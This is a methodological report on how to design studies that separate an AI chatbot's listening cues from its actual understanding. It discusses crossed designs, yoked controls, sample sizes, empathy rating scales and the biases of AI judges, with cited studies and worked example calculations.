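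Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate relationship advice and found that its wording affected the ratings far more than whether it was labelled as human or AI. In their first experiment, AI-written advice scored about 0.2 points lower out of 5 for overall quality when labelled as AI rather than human, and the overall effect of labels missed the study's strict threshold for significance. But the participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. If empathy matters as a sign of commitment, the label should matter more when the reply is addressed to the person rating it.

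Wenger and colleagues had participants choose between decks of replies accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Participants chose the human deck more often, but they rated the AI replies higher, including for making them feel heard. The AI ratings may have been inflated because people rated AI replies only when they had chosen to receive one. In an earlier experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, accurately labelled human and AI replies made people feel equally heard.

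Whether the label is a confound again depends on the claim. A study of how well a system understood people should hide the label, because it changes the rating without changing the understanding. If the study is about whether users feel heard, the label should stay visible, since users of ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine. Many of the comparisons that gave chatbots their reputation for empathy hid the source, so they probably overstate how much empathy users feel they receive.

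A label that changes ratings may not change outcomes. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave people in a nine-week online programme written feedback from either a therapist or an AI, with a psychologist checking the AI's messages. They told some participants the truth about the source and misled others. Before treatment, participants thought the programme would be more credible with human feedback. But neither the actual source nor what participants were told about it significantly affected their symptoms or their sense of working well with whoever wrote the feedback. The trial stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 participants, about 44 in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

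## Which study designs and measures would separate cues from understanding?

A researcher comparing finished products can study only the combinations of cues and understanding that the companies chose. If she controls the system, she can create the missing combinations, such as an assistant that understands well but gives no sign of listening. The result is a crossed design, in which each level of cues occurs with each level of understanding, and the smallest version has four groups.

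### Crossing cues with understanding

The table shows how such an experiment might turn out for the assistant that advises the woman with the late project. The scores are invented averages on a 7-point empathy scale.

| | No cues | Cues | Gain from cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Good understanding | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Gain from understanding | 1.2 | 0.6 | |

The effect of each factor is its average gain:

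cue effect = (1.6 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.3

understanding effect = (1.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.9

The interaction is how much the gain from cues changes when understanding is good instead of poor:

interaction = 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6

A company that tested only two of these assistants, one that understands poorly but gives cues (4.6) and one that understands well but doesn't (4.2), would choose the one that understands less, because it scored 0.4 points higher. With all four averages, the company could see that cues had added 1.6 points to that assistant's score, while good understanding had added only 1.2 to the other's.

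A negative interaction like this one would support the idea that cues count most when users have little else to judge by. It could also occur because some raters of the good replies had already chosen 6 or 7 on the scale, leaving the cues little room to raise the score. The researcher should therefore check how many people gave the top rating.

For written replies, the experiment has six steps:

1. Collect at least 30 messages, each with a fact that should change the advice. In the woman's case, her manager has already promised the client a date.
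2. Prepare one reply that takes account of the fact and one that doesn't.
3. Make a version of each reply with generic cues, such as "That sounds really stressful", and a version without them.
4. Ask people outside the main study whether the good and poor replies sound equally warm, and whether the cues changed the advice.
5. Assign raters to versions at random, so that nobody sees two versions of the same reply.
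6. Compare the four averages, and allow in the analysis for differences between messages as well as between raters. Otherwise a few unusual messages could produce the result.

The cues in step 3 have to be generic, because removing accurate paraphrases from the good replies would be over-adjustment. A separate experiment can compare correct, incorrect and missing paraphrases.

Random assignment also gives a firmer answer than adjusting ratings afterwards, as Arena does for length, because the researcher knows why the replies differ.

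### Making understanding worse without changing the tone

It is better to have a single model or writer produce both the good and the poor replies, because a weaker model used for the poor ones would also write differently.

In a withheld-context design, the researcher deletes the sentence about the client before the model sees the message, while the rater reads the full version. The model still writes naturally, and its failures resemble those of an assistant that has lost an earlier part of the conversation. However, its reply may include a question about the missing fact, and questions are listening cues, so the researcher needs to count them in both sets of replies. For speech, the researcher can delete a share of the words from the transcript, much as Collins and colleagues garbled what their human listeners heard.

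In a **swapped-detail design**, the researcher changes one fact in a finished reply. For example, "Tell him today so he can warn the client" becomes "Tell him today, before he promises the client a date". Everything else stays the same word for word, so tone can hardly explain a difference in ratings. However, raters who skim will miss the mistake. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which studies emotional support from chatbots, records whether a behaviour is present separately from how severe it is. The researcher can likewise ask whether the reply got anything wrong, and only then how much it matters, to distinguish raters who missed the mistake from those who forgave it.

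In a borrowed-reply design, raters see a reply that was written to a different person's message. If the researcher pairs up the messages, every reply can appear once with its own message and once with its partner's. Both conditions then contain the same replies, with the same length, warmth and number of cues, and differ only in how well the replies fit. The paired messages need to be on similar subjects, because advice about a bereavement would look like a technical fault after a message about a deadline, but not so similar that the borrowed reply still fits.

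### Yoked controls for speech

An assistant with well-timed "mm-hm"s may also produce more of them, so a simple comparison can't separate timing from frequency. Psychologists address this with a yoked control, in which one participant receives a replay of the cues another received live. Gratch and colleagues did this with the nods of their animated listener. Their earlier studies had compared the listener with a character that made random, neutral movements, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people had responded to the timing of the nods or to their number.

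A researcher can build a yoked control for a voice assistant by logging when each "mm-hm" occurred in one user's conversation and playing the sounds at the same points in another user's. The timer should run only while the second user is talking, or some of the sounds will play during silence or over the assistant's own voice.

Conversations also differ in length. When a speaker in Gratch and colleagues' replay group talked for longer than the recording, the system restarted the recording, so the number of nods was not strictly equal. Fixing the speaking time in advance would avoid this, and using each recording only once would keep every pair in the analysis.

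Adding a third group that hears no cues lets the researcher measure what cues add by themselves, by comparing that group with the one that hears replayed cues. Comparing replayed with live cues then shows what good timing adds. The same system has to produce the answers in all three groups, as it did in *TANDE*. The researcher should also record how much each person said, because cues may encourage people to say more.

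In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, Nyman, Noromies and colleagues (2025) came close to separating a human listener's delivery from the words. They interviewed 75 students in Finland by video about their well-being. One group had a live interviewer who could paraphrase and validate freely. A second group had the same interviewer live, but limited to six stock replies. The third group saw recorded clips of the same questions and replies, and believed the call was live. A person listened to them and chose each clip by the rules the live interviewer had followed.

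| Interview | Empathy (10 to 50) | "Fully understanding your concerns" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Live, free to paraphrase | 38.9 | 3.92 |
| Live, six stock replies | 38.5 | 3.54 |
| Recorded, six stock replies | 31.5 | 2.55 |

Removing the paraphrases made no significant difference, but replacing the live interviewer with clips did. The rating for understanding was a full point lower with the clips, even though both groups heard the same stock replies, chosen by the same rules. The live interviewer's nods, smiles and eye contact may have raised the rating, or the clips may have lowered it because their sound and picture didn't always match.

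The result for paraphrasing is much less certain. With 25 people per group, the true advantage of free paraphrase could be anywhere from −3.6 to 6.3 points. The published comparisons imply that the first total should be 39.9, so 38.9 may be a misprint.

### Matching written replies

A researcher comparing real chatbots can't control how well they understand users, but she can rewrite their replies in a common style. She might set a length of 120 to 140 words and a fixed order of tactics, such as sympathy, then validation, then advice. One editor or model should rewrite all the replies, including any that already fit the style, so that the rewriting doesn't become another difference between the chatbots.

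The researcher then has to check that the rewritten version kept the original content. Before the rewriting, someone lists every piece of advice, every fact and every statement about the person in the original. A second person, who hasn't seen the original, makes the same kind of list from the new version, and the researcher compares the two. The new version must also keep the original's mistakes. A capable language model may correct a reply that overlooked the promise to the client, which would erase the difference the study is meant to detect.

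The editor can add or remove generic tactics but should not change paraphrases, because adding one would give a chatbot credit for understanding that it hadn't shown.

Comparing replies matched for style shows which chatbot's content people prefer. It doesn't predict how people will rate the products, because each chatbot has its own style in actual use.

### How many people does this take?

The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

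n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which means that the study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. For a difference of 0.5 standard deviations the formula gives 63 people per group, and for 0.2 it gives 393. An exact calculation adds one person to each, making 64 and 394. The backchannel experiments that compared separate groups mostly had between 12 and 32 people in each.

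A crossed design uses participants efficiently because each one's data count towards both effects. With 128 participants in four groups of 32, a researcher can detect effects of 0.5 standard deviations for both cues and understanding.

Detecting an interaction takes far more people than detecting a main effect. If ratings in the invented example had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting the understanding effect of 0.9 points would take about 88 people, but detecting the interaction of −0.6 points would take about 784. The interaction is smaller, and because it is a difference between two differences, its margin of error is twice as large with the same number of people. A small study that finds no significant interaction therefore can't show that cues matter equally for good and bad systems.

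A study needs fewer participants if each person rates several replies. If two ratings by the same person correlate at .5, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 people in total instead of 788. But people who see many replies may guess what the study is about, especially if the same sympathetic phrase keeps appearing.

### Which rating instrument to use

None of the common instruments cleanly separates listening cues from understanding, but they fail in different ways.

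| Instrument | What people rate | Main problem here |
|---|---|---|
| Single item | One reply, usually from 1 to 5 | Raters choose their own meaning of empathy |
| CARE measure | A consultation, on ten items | Some items don't suit a chat |
| Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale | A system, on ten items | Understanding and trust share a subscale |
| Per-turn ratings (SENSE-7) | Every reply, overall and on seven dimensions | They take time, and the dimensions overlap |

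A single item is quick to answer, and researchers can make it less vague by telling raters what to look for. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, participants received the CARE measure as a guide before they scored replies on a single 5-point item. The researchers didn't use CARE for the scoring because its developers designed it for face-to-face consultations.

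On the CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy) measure, patients rate how good the doctor was at things such as "Really listening" and "Making a plan of action with you". *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* gives its internal consistency as .93, where 1 means the items rise and fall together perfectly. The same paper says that the developers regard the first six items as mainly about the emotional side of empathy. Those six include "Fully understanding your concerns", so a researcher who used this grouping would count an item about understanding as a measure of feeling.

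Nyman and colleagues found that two CARE items, about taking control and making a plan, hardly suited their interviews. Their 75 participants answered "not applicable" to these items 99 times, or about two thirds of the time. CARE also needs many raters. *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, an analysis of ratings of nine Japanese GPs, found that it took about 38 patients per doctor to tell the doctors apart reliably. Telling two similar chatbots apart might take at least as many raters per chatbot.

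The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale was built for machines and has separate subscales for "emotional responsiveness" and "understanding and trust". The second could reflect a system's manner as well as its understanding, because one of its four items is "I trusted the system", and people can trust a system for its manner. In the Chinese validation by Schmidmaier and colleagues, scores on this subscale didn't differ significantly between a game app designed to be unempathic and either of two empathic companions.

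If users rate each reply, a mistake planted in the assistant's fourth reply should lower that reply's score. Suh and colleagues collected reply-by-reply ratings in SENSE-7, a set of 695 conversations between employees of a technology company and four chatbots. Each reply got an overall label and labels on seven dimensions, including "cognitive understanding" and "interest". Users considered empathy relevant to only 46 percent of the replies, so an average over a whole conversation may be based on fewer than half of them. Longer replies did not get significantly higher ratings.

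Because users labelled the replies only after the conversation, a bad ending could have lowered their ratings of earlier replies. Asking for a rating after every reply would avoid this but would keep interrupting the conversation.

Defining the dimensions more carefully doesn't guarantee that raters will agree on them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts score 200 supportive text conversations. The experts agreed fairly well on whether the supporter encouraged elaboration (a median of .69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on "demonstrating understanding" (.43), even though the question defined it as paraphrasing. Crowdworkers gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of 21 items. In one dataset, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48 percent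 of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive.

### Testing whether two scales measure different things

A scale for understanding has discriminant validity if it measures something that scales for other qualities, such as warmth, don't. Researchers usually check this by looking at how strongly the scales correlate. The two subscales of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale correlate at .85 in English and .94 in Chinese. Schmidmaier and colleagues also found that, in both languages, a model with two underlying qualities fitted significantly better than a model with one, but the improvement was small in Chinese.

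These correlations may make the subscales look less distinct than they are. Participants watched videos of two systems designed to be empathic and two that weren't, so signs of warmth and signs of understanding probably appeared together. If they did, even perfectly separate scales would have produced correlated scores.

Another check is the variance inflation factor, which shows how well the other items predict a given item:

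VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

A variance inflation factor (VIF) above 10 means that the other items explain more than 90 percent of an item's variation. In the 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, eight of the nine items in one questionnaire had a VIF above 10, including those on feeling understood, validated and cared for. In SENSE-7, the seven dimensions had an internal consistency of .96, but users rated 8 percent of the replies poor on one dimension and good on another. Those replies are worth reading individually because users distinguished between the qualities when rating them.

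Correlations alone can't reveal a halo effect, so the researcher should also change one quality at a time. If there is no halo effect, swapping a detail should lower ratings of "The system understood my needs" without changing ratings of "The system expressed emotions". Adding an "mm-hm" should raise perceived attentiveness without affecting ratings of "The system understood my goals".

Existing results suggest that scales often fail this test. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot scored 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust when it displayed "thinking" text that emphasised expertise, and 61.7 when it displayed none. The text may have contained real evidence of understanding, so this result isn't conclusive. *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025) varied how a virtual human expressed empathy while trying to keep the meaning of its words constant.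 Ratings of affective empathy changed significantly, but ratings of cognitive understanding also showed a significant or nearly significant difference.

It also helps to ask participants to rate something the cues can't have changed, such as the clarity of the assistant's voice when both groups heard the same recording. If that rating rises too, the cues have produced a halo effect.

### Measures that don't rest on impressions

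The most direct way to find out whether an assistant has understood someone is to test it on details it could get wrong. The conversation needs a script or a set of planted facts so that the researcher knows the right answers.

In a **later recall** test, the user mentions early on that the client already has a date, then asks for help with an email several turns later. The researcher scores whether the assistant takes the date into account without a reminder. Repeating the fact isn't enough, because a program can copy it from the transcript. Users seem to apply a similar standard. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), participants credited chatbots with understanding when their responses went beyond repeating the user's own words. But even simple recall can impress people. One SENSE-7 participant wrote of feeling heard when the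 chatbot remembered a detail about shorter dog walks.

**Noticing a contradiction.** In this test, the user says that nobody knows about a delay, then later mentions that a colleague has offered to cover for her. An assistant that is following the conversation should ask about this or allow for it in its reply. The researcher also needs conversations without a contradiction, because an assistant that constantly says "Can I just check?" would otherwise get a perfect score. A fair score is the percentage of real contradictions the assistant catches minus the percentage of consistent conversations in which it raises a false alarm. An assistant that catches 80 percent of contradictions but raises false alarms in 70 percent of consistent conversations would score 10 points, while one that catches 60 percent and raises false alarms in 5 percent would score 55.

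**Corrections in the next turn.** People often reveal a misunderstanding by what they say next, such as "No, I meant the client". In SENSE-7, one user had to give four rounds of feedback to get a detailed plan for losing weight and preparing for a backpacking trip. Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply were also longer (11.7 turns compared with 9.5), and users wrote longer messages in them. Users may have been explaining themselves again, but longer conversations also have more chances to include a poor reply.

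Users correct AI systems in ordinary use, so companies can count corrections without running an experiment. But the count is misleading on its own, because users may not notice a mistake or may be too polite to correct it. If the facts are scripted, the researcher can divide the number of corrections by the number of mistakes. If cues lower that fraction, they are stopping users from catching errors.

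### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Language models can score thousands of replies for very little money, and they don't get tired or feel flattered. The best evidence that their scores match people's comes from *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 968 people tried to comfort a language model playing someone in trouble, for instance after losing a job. An AI judge gave them points for validating, paraphrasing and encouraging the other person to say more. It took points off for giving unsolicited advice, talking about themselves and dismissing feelings.

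The researchers then showed 150 people pairs drawn from a sample of 150 of these conversations and asked which conversation in each pair showed better empathic communication. An AI judge also chose between pairs, and the ranking from its choices correlated with the ranking from people's choices at ρ = 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order.

This agreement doesn't show that either ranking measures understanding, because people and the judge could both be rewarding listening cues. If each ranking correlated at .92 with the number of cues and the rankings had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at about .85 (.92 × .92). This is a real possibility because the judge's scoring rules reward validation and paraphrase, which are both cues. Nobody tested separately whether the people giving comfort had understood the problem.

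The high correlation also depends on how much the conversations varied. When two conversations differed by only one point on the judge's scoring scale, people chose the higher-scoring one 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 73 percent for a difference of five points and 93 percent for ten. Kumar and colleagues also had four AI models play the comforter, and all four produced high-scoring replies with similar phrasing. The judge may be little help in choosing between two chatbots like these, even if it can distinguish clumsy people from skilled ones.

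AI judges do worse at predicting how users rate their own conversations. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate users' empathy ratings for 672 conversations in SENSE-7. Its estimates correlated with the users' ratings at only .37. It picked the right one of five levels 49 percent of the time, while always answering "very good" would have been right 47 percent of the time. Users rated 90 percent of the conversations good or very good, which makes a high correlation hard to achieve. But some users also had expectations that didn't appear in the transcript.

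Similarly, an AI judge that closely matches experts may be a poor guide to whether users feel heard. In their 2025 study, Kumar and colleagues found that an AI judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But on six of nine items, the people who had received the support agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts.

AI judges have known biases, including preferences for longer answers and sensitivity to emotional language (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated at .87 with its actual length, compared with .44 for people's ratings. The paper also points out that combining several judges reduces random disagreement but not a bias they all share.

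A researcher can test a judge for such biases with pairs of replies that have the same content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this for formatting. Two people preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. To test listening cues, the researcher could add "That sounds really stressful" to one reply in each pair and ask which shows better understanding of the facts. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. The same judge should nearly always prefer the correct reply when the other has a detail swapped.

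It is safer to ask judges narrow questions, such as "Does this reply take account of the promise to the client?", because they have right answers that a person can check on a sample. A judge asked "How empathic is this reply?" is more likely to reward listening cues.

### What to do with a small budget

The table ranks the controls by how much they would help a small team. Rater costs come from earlier studies. Schmidmaier and colleagues paid €1.60 for each completed survey, which took about eight minutes. Gratch and colleagues paid $20 for an hour in the lab in 2007, and Suh and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation beyond the first five. The working times are rough estimates.

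| Rank | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plant a fact in each of 30 messages and score whether each system uses it | Three days' work, no raters |
| 2 | Count the words, tactics and backchannels in each system's replies | One day's work |
| 3 | Ask separately about attentiveness and understanding, and add an item that cues can't affect | Under a minute per rater |
| 4 | Cross generic cues with a swapped detail, using 128 raters | €205 and two days' work |
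| 5 | Have 128 people rate their own conversations, reply by reply | About $1,280 |
| 6 | Increase the raters to 788, to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations | About €1,260 |
| 7 | For voice systems, compare silent, replayed and live cues in groups of 64 | About $3,840, plus the software |

The test with planted facts comes first because it measures understanding directly. If the system with the higher empathy rating also used fewer of the facts, the team will know not to treat the rating as a measure of understanding, even if it lacks the resources to find out what raised the rating. A team that builds voice products should move the last control up to fifth place, since written replies can't show the effect of a spoken "mm-hm".

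The first four controls together cost about €205 and take a little over a week's work. They would reliably detect a cue effect of 0.5 standard deviations but could miss one of 0.2 standard deviations.
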